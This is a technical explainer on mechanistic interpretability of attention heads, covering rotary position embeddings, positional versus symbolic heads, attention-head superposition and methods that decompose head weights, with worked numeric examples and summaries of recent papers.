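Heads can also move position vectors between tokens. In a model like GPT-2, one head could attend from the current token to its earlier occurrence at position m and copy p_m to the destination. A later head could then rotate p_m forward by one step and attend to position m + 1, which holds the token that followed last time. This would make an induction head without a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues note that this second way to build induction heads is available in models with positions in the residual stream, but not in their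 own models. After the first head has run, the destination holds both its own position vector and p_m. Averaging over texts recovers only the destination's own vector, because m differs between texts, but p_m determines where the later head attends.

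## Position and content under rotary embeddings

Models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors. The input to the first layer then contains only token embeddings, so the four-term expansion has no position vectors. RoPE applies position inside the head, between W_Q and W_K, which gives the head a different QK matrix for each distance between destination and source.

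### One matrix for each distance

In plane t, which is one pair of coordinates, RoPE turns the query at position i counterclockwise by the angle θ_t i, and the key at position j by θ_t j. The number θ_t is the plane's frequency, in radians per step. If T(i) makes all the turns for position i, the score is:

```
score_ij = (T(i) q_i) · (T(j) k_j) = q_i^T T(i)^T T(j) k_j = q_i^T R(d) k_j      d = i - j

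W_QK(d)  = W_Q^T R(d) W_K
```

The product of the two rotations, R(d), depends only on the distance d and rotates plane t clockwise by θ_t d. At distance 0 it is the identity, so W_QK(0) is W_Q^T W_K. This matrix only scores the destination's attention to itself. The score for any other source uses a different matrix, W_QK(d), for its distance d. W_OV is the same at every distance.

The toy head has a d_head of 2 and therefore one plane. Only the block of W_QK with tokens 0 and 1 as rows and tokens 2 and 3 as columns is nonzero. With a frequency of 1, that block changes like this:

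```
   d = 0            d = 1              d = 2
| 3  0 |     |  1.62  2.52 |     | -1.25   2.73 |
| 0  3 |     | -2.52  1.62 |     | -2.73  -1.25 |
```

In the sequence 2, 3, 0, token 2 is two steps back from the last position and token 3 is one. The scores are −1.25 for token 2, 2.52 for token 3 and 0 for token 0, which gives attention weights of 0.02, 0.91 and 0.07. The head attends to token 3 even though W_Q^T W_K pairs token 0 with token 2. With a frequency of 0.001, the block barely changes over two steps, and the head attends to token 2 with a weight of 0.909, as it did without RoPE.

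The family has one member per distance, but a fixed set of matrices generates all of them:

```
W_QK(d) = sum over planes of  cos(θ_t d) C_t + sin(θ_t d) S_t
```

C_t is W_Q^T W_K restricted to plane t, and S_t is the same product with a quarter turn between the two factors. Each has rank at most 2. With a d_head of 64 there are 32 planes, so 64 of these matrices determine every score at every distance.

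Building the family from a model's weights requires knowing which coordinates form a pair. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that in the four models it studies, coordinate j pairs with coordinate j + d_head/2, not with its neighbor. Treating the first half of the coordinates as the fast ones therefore mixes up fast and slow planes. This mistake is easy to miss because W_QK(0) is correct under any pairing.

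### One cosine per plane

Within a plane, the dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Write q_t and k_t for the parts of the query and key in plane t, and φ_t for the counterclockwise angle from q_t to k_t before RoPE acts. The score is then:

```
score_ij = sum over planes of  |q_t| |k_t| cos(θ_t d - φ_t)
```

The two lengths and φ_t depend on what the residual stream holds at the two positions. Distance appears only inside the cosine, which reaches its maximum at d = φ_t / θ_t and again each time d increases by 2π / θ_t.

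RoPE usually takes its frequencies from the sinusoidal encoding of Vaswani and colleagues, so they run from 1 down to nearly 1/10,000. Here is the cosine factor for a fast plane and for two versions of a slow one:

| Distance | θ = 1, φ = 1 | θ = 0.001, φ = 0 | θ = 0.001, φ = π/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.000 | 0.002 |
| 4 | −0.99 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
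| 100 | 0.04 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.540 | 0.841 |

The fast plane can pick out the previous token. If the query and key lengths in that plane multiply to 10, the previous token scores 10 and its neighbors score 5.4, so its attention weight is about 100 times theirs (ignoring the division by the square root of d_head). As with sinusoidal vectors, other planes are needed to rule out the false matches farther back.

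In the slow plane with φ = 0, the factor falls by only half a percent over 100 tokens. Among sources that close, nearly all the differences in score come from the lengths and angles, that is, from content. Over 1,000 tokens the factor falls by almost half, so in a long text distance also affects the score.

The last column has the same low frequency but starts a quarter turn away, where the cosine is steepest. If the query and key lengths multiply to 50, the score rises by 5 over 100 tokens, which multiplies the attention weight by about 150. A plane with a low frequency can therefore still be sensitive to position, depending on the angle between the query and key and on their lengths.

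### Slow planes that carry position

Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found slow planes of this kind in trained models, mostly by studying Phi-1, a 2023 Microsoft model. Phi-1 has a d_head of 64 but rotates only 32 coordinates, which form 16 planes. Jonasson averaged each head's queries and keys over all positions, so that the sum of cosines depends on distance alone.

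The fastest plane behaves as the table suggests. In the heads with the longest average keys there, the angle between query and key is around 1 radian. The plane turns 1 radian per step, so its contribution peaks at the previous token. (The printed formula in the paper adds the rotation to φ, but this reading and the paper's bounds work only with the minus sign used here.)

The longest queries and keys are in plane 12, which has a frequency of 0.001. Over Phi-1's maximum length of 2,048 tokens it turns just under a third of a circle. In the head that Jonasson examined most closely, this plane contributes about −35 to the score at distance 0 and even less farther back. Jonasson calls such a plane a rotary offset feature, meaning that its contribution is below the distance-0 value at every other distance up to the maximum length p_max. Two conditions follow:

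```
θ < 2π / p_max              the plane never completes a turn
φ > π + p_max θ / 2         the contribution falls before it rises, and doesn't get back in time
```

For plane 12 in Phi-1, φ has to be at least 4.17 radians. If φ is exactly 4.17 and the lengths multiply to 68, the contribution starts at −35, falls to −68 about 1,000 tokens back, and returns to −35 at 2,048. After division by 8, the square root of d_head, this drop lowers the score by about 4, enough to cut an attention weight by a factor of about 60.

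At distances up to about 50, removing the slow plane shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so the relative attention weights after softmax barely change. Farther back, the faster planes come into alignment again and would draw attention to distant tokens if the slow plane didn't lower their scores. A head that attends to the last few tokens can therefore depend on a very slow plane for its positional pattern.

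The same plane also separates tokens by content. In a text of more than 800 tokens, only the keys of the end-of-text marker and the first line break pointed along the queries instead of away from them. Both tokens drew a large share of the attention from all over the text.

Jonasson found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In each of the three models, only 28% to 31% of the planes are slow enough to satisfy the first condition, but those planes contained 92% to 100% of the unusually long keys, depending on the model and the cutoff. Averaging removes anything that depends on particular tokens, though, and Jonasson ignores Phi-1's unrotated coordinates. The analysis describes the average positional pattern of these heads and gives little evidence of how much content the slow planes carry.

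### High frequencies for position, low frequencies for meaning

Much of the discussion of RoPE starts from a simple division, in which heads use high frequencies to attend by position and low frequencies to attend by meaning. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) argues for this view.

RoPE does not by itself make attention decay with distance, although it is often justified that way. If the entries of queries and keys are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, rotating a key doesn't change its distribution, so scores at distance 1 and distance 1,000 follow the same distribution. Any preference for nearby tokens has to come from what W_Q and W_K learn.

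For the positional half of the claim, they constructed weights that make attention peak at any chosen distance, and found heads in Gemma 7B that closely resemble this construction. For the other half, they tested Gemma 2B without the rotation in its slowest planes. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance improved when the model kept only the fastest 75% of the frequencies.

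Urrutia and colleagues define positional and symbolic behavior without mentioning frequencies. They consider how a fixed destination's scores with the earlier positions change when the vectors at those positions swap places. A head acts positionally on a text if each position keeps its score, and symbolically if each score moves with its vector. Suppose "cat" is at position 1 with a score of 3, and "dog" is at position 2 with a score of 1. After the swap, a positional head gives "dog" the 3 because "dog" is now at position 1, while a symbolic head still gives "cat" the 3.

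A head can do both on the same text only if all the scores are equal. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version that allows for approximate behavior:

```
variance of the scores  ≤    mean squared change when contents trade places and positions stay
                           + mean squared change when positions trade places and contents stay
```

If both changes are small, the scores hardly vary and the head spreads its attention evenly. The definitions apply to a head's behavior on a given text, not to its weights. For example, any rotary head acts positionally on a text in which all earlier tokens have the same key. A head without position encoding acts symbolically on every text.

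To measure real heads, researchers gave models 256 statements like "Alice likes the color Red" and then a question about one of the people. They swapped statements, averaged each head's attention over each statement, and scored how well the averages stayed in place (positional behavior) or moved with the content (symbolic behavior). Since a rotary score is a sum over planes, they could also score each plane as a separate head. In Gemma-2 2B, which has 208 heads with 128 planes each, slow planes behaved symbolically and moderately fast planes positionally. Early layers tended to be more positional and late layers more symbolic. The analysis also covered models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families.

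The fastest planes scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means their attention is nearly even. Averaging over each statement may contribute to that result. A statement like the one about Alice has about six tokens, and the fastest plane completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, so averaging flattens the attention of a plane that picks out single tokens. The test therefore can't detect a previous-token head. Whether a frequency counts as high also depends on the scale being tested. To single out one statement among 256, a plane has to turn slowly enough that it doesn't realign elsewhere in the text.

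Their causal evidence comes from much smaller models, with one layer and one head that uses a single plane. They fixed the plane's frequency, trained the model, and repeated this for many frequencies on two tasks:

- In the index task, the input is a list of symbols and then a number, such as "C A D B 2", and the answer is the symbol at that position, counting from 0 ("D"). They prove that a head that acts symbolically can't solve it.
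- In the retrieval task, the input is a list of symbols with numbers attached, such as "A1 B2 C3", followed by a bare symbol such as "B", and the answer is "B2". A simple head that acts positionally can't solve it.

Models failed on the index task with low frequencies and on the retrieval task with high frequencies. The trained index models used the same mechanism as the proof, in which all keys point in one direction regardless of the symbol and the angle of the query encodes the requested position.

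The errors also depended on where the answer was in the text. Index models with too low a frequency did worst on answers in the middle. Neighboring positions get nearly the same score, and an answer in the middle has neighbors on both sides, while one at the edge has them on only one. Retrieval models with too high a frequency did best in the middle. In the constructed solution, the query cancels the rotation exactly for a match at the center, but a match near either end loses some of its score.

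In a third task, the model must find the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, which requires both matching and order. Models with a single plane couldn't solve it. Adding a plane with frequency 0 was enough, as long as the other plane didn't rotate too fast. The unrotated plane finds the matches, and the rotating plane can favor the later one.

In these small models, the frequency determines what a head can learn. Urrutia and colleagues didn't change the frequencies in the large models, so the evidence there is correlational, and it comes from one task.

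*AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets each head learn its own rotary frequencies during training. In models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, this gave higher average benchmark accuracy than standard RoPE or versions with some or all of the rotation removed. Deeper layers learned lower frequencies on average, which fits the shift from positional to symbolic heads in Gemma-2 2B. Computing W_QK(d) for such a model requires each head's own frequencies.

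A fixed list of frequencies wastes capacity because some heads use only a few of their planes. In one experiment, a head with 8 dimensions was trained to decide whether a marked token lies in a window 32 positions wide. It used mainly its second plane and barely used the others. With the usual frequencies, that plane turns 0.1 radians per step, so its cosine stays positive for about 31 positions, nearly the width of the window. When the window was wider, the head used slower planes. In Llama-3-8B, head 17 in layer 29 attends to one or two tokens however long the text is and uses very few planes, while head 13 in layer 0 spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens and uses its planes fairly evenly.

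### Estimating position dependence from the weights

All of these measurements need text. Bento, in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, asks how much the QK family itself changes with distance. The first step is to split each member into a static part and a part that rotation adds:

```
W_QK(d) = W_QK(0) + P(d)         P(d) = W_Q^T (R(d) - I) W_K

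ρ = average over d = 1, 2, 4, 8, ... of  ||P(d)||_F^2 / ||W_QK(0)||_F^2
```

Each distance is double the previous one, up to the model's maximum text length, so that the distances cover the planes that rotate slowly as well as those that rotate quickly. If ρ is 0, the scores don't depend on position at any of these distances, whatever the input. The rescalings and rotations within planes that RoPE still permits can't change ρ, because it depends only on the matrices W_QK(d).

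For the toy head, the ratio at distance d is 2(1 − cos θd), where θ is the frequency. The average of this ratio over distances 1, 2, 4 and 8, ρ, is about 2.3 when θ is 1 and about 0.00002 when θ is 0.001.

An induction head looks for a match at any distance, so its ρ should be low. The results that Bento reports for each model agree:

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Position of the ten strongest induction heads |
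| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% by ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

Bento interprets ρ as a head's capacity to respond to position, not how much it does so. A head with a high ρ may ignore position on a particular text because the residual stream there has no component along the directions through which the head responds to position. Bento also describes a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction. A correlation can't establish that it is necessary, and in Mistral-7B the ten strongest induction heads are all included only when the cutoff is raised to the 30th percentile of ρ.

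The choice of distance 0 as the reference is a weakness, because W_QK(0) describes only how a token scores itself. Suppose a head acts through one plane with frequency 0.001, with every query along one direction and every key along another, at a fixed angle φ. Its matrix at distance d is then a constant matrix times cos(θd − φ). Over distances from 1 to 1,024, two values of φ give:

| φ | Cosine at distance 0 | Cosine at distance 1,024 | ρ |
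| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 18 |

The second head's scores change less than twice as much with distance as the first head's, but its ρ is about 800 times as high because the static matrix in the denominator happens to be small. Averaging the reference over many distances would reduce this problem.

Using norms of W_QK gives ρ two more weaknesses. It changes with constants that softmax ignores, although Bento argues that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps these constants small. It also counts every direction of the residual stream equally, including directions along which real tokens never vary.

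The paper, an extended abstract for a workshop, covers four models without constants in their queries and keys. Its one application is to YaRN, which changes the rotary frequencies so that a model can read longer texts. In Mistral-7B, applying YaRN to every head raised perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest ρ raised it to 12.92. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 5.44 without YaRN, 162.96 with it on every head, and 130.34 with it on that half. Bento reports no comparison with a random half, and changing fewer heads might raise perplexity less whichever heads they are.

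### Heads with coordinates that never rotate

Some architectures separate the two kinds of matching in advance. In a partial rotary model, RoPE turns only some of the query and key coordinates. With r for the rotated rows of W_Q and W_K and u for the unrotated ones, the family becomes:

```
W_QK(d) = W_Q,u^T W_K,u  +  W_Q,r^T R(d) W_K,r
```

The first, unrotated term is the same at every distance, and an analyst can compute attention from each term alone. But the labels "content" and "position" are only approximate, because the rotated term also depends on tokens, through the lengths and angles of queries and keys, and the unrotated term can use any position information that earlier heads have written to the residual stream.

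Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, applied this split to L14H1, a head in Pythia-1B. The model reads nested brackets of four types and has to predict the next closing bracket, which must match the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. L14H1 has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates. Ji and colleagues measured how often the position with the most attention was the matching opener:

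| Scores computed from | Matching opener gets the most attention |
| --- | --- |
| all coordinates | 17.57% |
| unrotated coordinates only | 15.27% |
| rotated coordinates only | 0.041% |

The unrotated coordinates account for most of the head's success. The texts were 80 tokens long, so choosing a position at random would succeed at least 1.25% of the time. The rotated coordinates do far worse than chance, so they consistently favor other positions. Even the complete head puts the matching opener first in fewer than one in five cases, so this is at best a partial mechanism.

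In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues replaced the key at the matching opener with the key from the same position in another text, which had a different type of bracket there. This kept the rotation the same and changed only the content. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. The two texts also differed in everything before the bracket, so the change in bracket type may not explain the whole drop.

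On the OV side, removing the three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets from the head's output lowered the model's accuracy on closing brackets by 8.2 percentage points, from 61.4%. L14H1 therefore finds the opener mainly by content and then writes information about which closer should follow. This evidence comes from one head on artificial strings.

Multi-head latent attention, which the company DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2, goes further. To save memory, each layer compresses the residual stream at a source into one short vector that all heads share. Every head computes its values and the unrotated part of its keys from that vector. The rotated part of the key comes directly from the residual stream:

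```
c_j       = normalized W_D x_j                      shared by all heads
key_j     = ( W_UK c_j ,  T(j) W_KR x_j )           unrotated part, rotated part
value_j   = W_UV c_j
```

Apart from the normalization, W_OV is W_O W_UV W_D. All heads in a layer therefore read the information they move from the same subspace, and they compute their unrotated keys from it too. In standard attention, each head reads from its own subspace.

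S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained such a model with 114 million parameters and examined the shared vector, which has 128 numbers. They fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a property from a vector. At layer 12 the results were:

| Property | From the shared vector | From the residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% |
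| part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| position, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% |

They conclude that the shared vector holds content and discards position, but it loses some of both. They call its 21.7% accuracy on position barely above chance, although that is about three and a half times the chance rate of 6.25%. The residual stream itself reached only 37.2%, so there was less position information to lose. At layer 20, the vector kept only about a third of the residual stream's accuracy on token identity.

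Probes also measure only what a linear classifier can recover, which may differ from what the heads use. S and colleagues studied a single training run with no standard model of the same size for comparison, and they present their findings as hypotheses. Splitting this model's QK family into its two terms, as Ji and colleagues did for Pythia-1B, would test more directly whether the heads match content through the shared vector.

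## When a single head is not the right unit

In trained models, a head can perform several unrelated functions or share one with other heads. Its W_QK and W_OV therefore may not describe a single, complete mechanism.

### One head with several jobs

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three main jobs. It attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" when the tokenizer splits "interpretability", and from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model keep track of line width. These three patterns covered most of the examples they looked at. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote most, and plotted each set along the few directions in which it varied most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in every plot, so they differ inside the head as well as in the tokens it attends to.

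A summary score such as the eigenvalue copying score combines a head's different behaviors into one number, so a head that copies one kind of token and suppresses another can score 0.

The jobs may still be separate in what the head writes. W_OV can have rank up to d_head, so the head can write the result of each job in a different direction, and later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell which one occurred. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether their head keeps its jobs separate. They suggest testing this directly by finding weights for three heads that each do one of the jobs, and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output.

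### Three phrases in two heads

The phrases "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" caused errors in a single head because its OV column for "keep" is the same whatever the current token is. Two heads can handle one phrase each. They can also handle a third phrase, "keep ... on track", without a third head. Here are possible OV entries for the source token "keep":

| Next token | Head 1 | Head 2 |
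| --- | --- | --- |
| "mind" | 3 | −3 |
| "bay" | −3 | 3 |
| "track" | 1 | 1 |

With the following attention weights on "keep", the right word always gets the largest boost:

| Current token | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 | "mind" | "bay" | "track" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "in" | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| "at" | 0 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| "on" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

After "on", both heads attend to "keep". Their large effects on "mind" and "bay" cancel, and their small boosts to "track" add up.

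Neither head alone shows how the model completes "keep ... on track", because the largest positive entry in each column belongs to another phrase. Switching off head 1 after "on" leaves boosts of −3, 3 and 1, so the model would favor "bay". Head 1 also raises "track", and it raises "mind" as much as it lowers "bay", so an analyst who concluded from this test that its job is to suppress "bay" would miss its other effects.

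Researchers call this attention-head superposition. A layer has more mechanisms than heads, so some mechanisms exist only as combinations of heads. Two heads can store more than three phrases if each phrase uses its own mixture of them. For example, each phrase can have its own angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, with attention weights of cos θ and sin θ in the two heads and OV entries for its last word of 10 cos θ and 10 sin θ. When one phrase appears, the boost to another phrase's last word is 10 times the cosine of the difference between their angles, so the correct word always gets the largest boost. With five phrases spaced 22.5 degrees apart, that boost is only 0.76 larger than the next largest.

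Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly of Anthropic studied a toy model of this effect in work published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from this work in which two heads implement five mechanisms. *Gated Attention Blocks* calls the training task OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, which are phrases like the three above, where the same source token should promote different words depending on the destination.

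A toy task can seem to demonstrate attention head superposition without requiring it. In the discussion under the post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, one of its authors agreed that a single head could solve the post's task if d_head is at least 4. A model with two heads and a d_head of 1 still solved it perfectly, and that solution did depend on interference between the heads. The author also came to think that "true" superposition requires more than heads that have several jobs, share a job or interfere with each other.

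### Evidence from trained models

Showing that heads share a job is easier than showing that a layer has more mechanisms than heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which". Over 10 million tokens, three heads in layer 1 each explained more than 10% of the variance in this feature. Together, the layer's heads move the information from "Which" to later tokens.

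In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 features to predict the output of one layer in an 18-layer model, letting each feature move information with its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. Restricting every feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection.

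Any restriction makes the layer harder to fit, so some loss was inevitable, but this loss is large. Jermyn and colleagues treat it as moderate evidence for superposition and describe their results as preliminary. They also found signs that mechanisms extend over several layers. Training features jointly on the values of layers 4 and 10 required about half as many active features as training on each layer separately.

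Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that they suspect superposition but have no confirmed example in a real language model. The two positions are compatible because Luger and colleagues are looking for a specific behavior that makes little sense in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. Heads that share a job don't count if each is understandable on its own. Luger and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture anything that happens in real heads.

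### Replacing a layer with narrower heads

Instead of looking for combinations of heads by hand, one can train a replacement for the whole layer with many simpler heads. He and colleagues call their version Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa). Each unit in it has a W_OV of rank 1, so it reads one direction w_v and writes one direction w_o:

```
z_i      = sum of A_ij (w_v · x_j) over all j ≤ i
output_i = z_i w_o
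```

The number z_i measures how active the unit is at position i, and the terms of the sum show which sources made it active. A layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads. Its replacement has about 6,000 units, but only the 64 most active contribute at each position. Training adjusts the units until their combined output matches the layer's.

Each unit's QK circuit has 64 dimensions, as many as an ordinary head's. He and colleagues found that using fewer made the fit much worse, so they saved parameters by having each group of 64 units share one W_Q and one W_K. Lorsa therefore simplifies what a unit moves far more than where it attends.

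About a quarter of the units correspond to several of the original heads. One unit predicts "you" by induction, for example when "thank" appears again after an earlier "thank you". Heads L5H0 and L5H7 of Pythia-160M contribute to it almost equally. Both are induction heads, so they share the same function, and this is not the kind of example Luger and colleagues are looking for.

Some units have very specific functions. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units move information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and 36 is the only number that fits all three.

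Luger and colleagues point out that the rank-1 design splits copying by induction into many units, because this copying needs many OV directions. For example, He and colleagues list separate induction units for "ve", last names and abbreviations, although one rule could describe them all. The replacement is also a different network, with 18 million parameters per layer of Pythia-160M instead of 2.25 million. Matching the original layer's output doesn't prove that it computes that output in the same way.

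### Splitting the model's own weights

Parameter decomposition works on the original weights. The SVD splits the matrices of one head at a time, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats the weights of all heads in a layer as one matrix and writes it as a sum of rank-1 subcomponents. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they don't have to be at right angles to each other. With h for the head, the query and key weights and the attention score at distance d become:

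```
W_Q^h = sum over m of u_Qm^h v_Qm^T        W_K^h = sum over n of u_Kn^h v_Kn^T

score^h = sum over m, n of (v_Qm · x_i) (u_Qm^h · R(d) u_Kn^h) (v_Kn · x_j)
```

The read directions v_Qm and v_Kn are the same for every head. Only the middle factor depends on the head, so one pair of subcomponents can respond to the same thing in every head, with a different strength and range in each.

To choose among the many possible sums, the method trains a second network to predict which subcomponents are needed at each token. It keeps the number of needed subcomponents small, and it requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. If two subcomponents cancel, removing both might leave the output unchanged while removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as needed.

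The researchers applied this to a language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents stayed in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. Most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 had nonzero weights in every head, but this alone is weak evidence that the heads share functions.

Removing subcomponents gives stronger evidence. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active on nearly all tokens, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. L1H1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and would normally be called the layer's previous-token head. But removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that attends to them. These heads' OV circuits mostly read from different subspaces, which may let the layer move more information from recent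 tokens than one head could, although the measured differences from random matrices are small.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common words, again in most heads. L1H2 attends to such tokens only when they are very recent, while L1H4 attends to them from far away. L1H1 contributes to both this behavior and attention to the previous token, so it has several functions and shares each with other heads.

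A more selective query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both interactions are strongest in L1H3 and weaker in L1H5. The same four value subcomponents, each spanning more than one head, are the most likely to accompany either key. A fifth accompanies only the "there" key. The detectors are crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

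The decomposition is far from exact. When it uses only the subcomponents identified as necessary, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which the original model had already reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The test with damaging combinations also gives much worse results when the search for them runs longer. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such combinations wouldn't necessarily be desirable. In some decompositions, they also saw signs that a single subcomponent did two unrelated jobs, one when its input was positive and the other when it was negative.

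### Tying weights to features

*Weights Read and Write Features* extends parameter decomposition to larger models, including Qwen-3-8B. Its method, ASPD, learns sparse activation features together with the rank-1 weight components. Each feature switches one component on or off, so someone can look up what the component means. ASPD also trains the components to reproduce the weight matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

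The paper compares ASPD with the method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a test in which a language model has to pick out the one text that doesn't belong with four others that activate a component. On an MLP matrix in Gemma-2 2B, ASPD scored 0.62 and the older method scored 0.20, which is chance. The older method's components also overlapped much more in the tokens that activated them (0.44, compared with 0.03). The chance-level score may mean that the older method didn't train properly on this model, because it did find interpretable subcomponents in the small model in its own paper. Adding ASPD's local training signal improved the older method, but it still did worse than ASPD.

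ASPD drops the requirement that unneeded components can be removed independently, because that requirement had mixed or negative effects in the researchers' tests. As a result, good reconstruction with ASPD is weaker evidence that the components it leaves out do nothing.

The method also recovered the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John without using any labels for the heads. It scores the connection between two components by multiplying how strongly the first writes when the second is active by how well the first's write direction matches the second's read direction. A component of L3H0 that detects repeated names and an induction component of L5H5 both feed the inhibition mechanism in L8H6. Wang and colleagues had already found these roles by experiment. The head is still a useful location here, but the mechanism is a small part of it. Recovering a known circuit is an easier test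 than finding an unknown one, because the researchers know which components to look for.

### Recovering known heads from their subspaces

If heads with related jobs read and write similar parts of the residual stream, it should be possible to find them by comparing their weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* tests this. Take a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one head's write subspace, and a matrix U' that does the same for another head's read subspace. Then:

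```
overlap = ||U^T U'||_F^2 = sum of squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces
```

Inserting a matrix M or N inside a head can't affect the overlap.

The test ranks pairs of heads by overlap and checks whether the heads near the top belong to a list of 36 heads in GPT-2 Small with known roles, mostly in the sentences about Mary and John. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A random ranking would get roughly 0.25, since 36 of the 144 heads are on the list. Averaged over query, key and value inputs, the results were:

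| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.251 | 0.190 |

The kernel is better than the composition score in all three models, but even in GPT-2 Small its score is much closer to chance than to perfect. For value inputs in GPT-2 Small, it scored 0.289, while a measure based on aligning the matrices scored 0.428.

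Another test is whether heads of the same class have similar weights. In GPT-2 Small, a random pair from the same class had a higher overlap than a random pair of other heads about 81% of the time, and a higher composition score 79% of the time. In Qwen2-0.5B, the composition score did slightly better, at 80% compared with 78% for overlap.

The researchers also used the kernel to find L4H7, a head nobody had listed. The weights showed that it overlaps strongly with many earlier and later heads, but the researchers had to run the model and look at its attention patterns to learn that it mostly attends to its own position.

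The evaluation treats each head as having one role. It labels L10H7 a negative name mover, but the paper notes that this head also scores highly as an induction head. Copy suppression accounts for both labels, so the head may have only one job. The kernel also misses some known links, such as those from heads that detect repeated tokens to the inhibition heads' keys. All the models have fewer than a billion parameters, and many of the scores that identify hubs are tied in models whose heads share keys and values.

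### Training heads whose values are readable

Instead of looking for readable units after training, one can build them into the model. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, passes each head's value through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

```
output_i = W_O (sum of A_ij sigmoid(W_V x_j))
```

A value of 0.9 in some coordinate, or channel, then means that its feature is almost certainly present at the source. The sigmoid acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the value space a privileged basis. Without the sigmoid, N can mix the coordinates, so they have no such meaning. The head no longer has a single W_OV that applies to every input. In a one-layer model, the table W_U W_O sigmoid(W_V W_E) still shows what each source token contributes, and its rank is still at most d_head.

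Oskin leaves W_O unrestricted. An earlier design tied each head's output to the vocabulary to make it readable as tokens, but the values became constants because the head could lower the loss by favoring common tokens regardless of the text.

Extra training penalties push the channels to respond clearly and, in some designs, rarely. In five designs with 125 million parameters, 44% to 62% of the channels became selective detectors, and in the deepest layers the share reached 70% to 95%. Oskin reports no clear loss of quality on tests of word prediction, grammar and science questions. The main drawback was higher perplexity on LAMBADA, a word prediction test, when every head used the simple sigmoid design. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be noise. Some models that combined many sigmoid heads with a few ordinary ones became unstable during training.

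These readable channels are smaller units than heads, so a head with several jobs is less of a problem. But the QK circuit is unchanged, and the design doesn't prevent several heads from sharing a job.

### Heads that still make sense alone

A single head can still be a useful unit, and induction heads are the best example. Jermyn and colleagues found that their induction features relied mainly on heads already known for induction, even though each feature could have combined any heads in the layer. Another example is L10H7, where one main role accounts for most of the head's direct effect on ordinary text.

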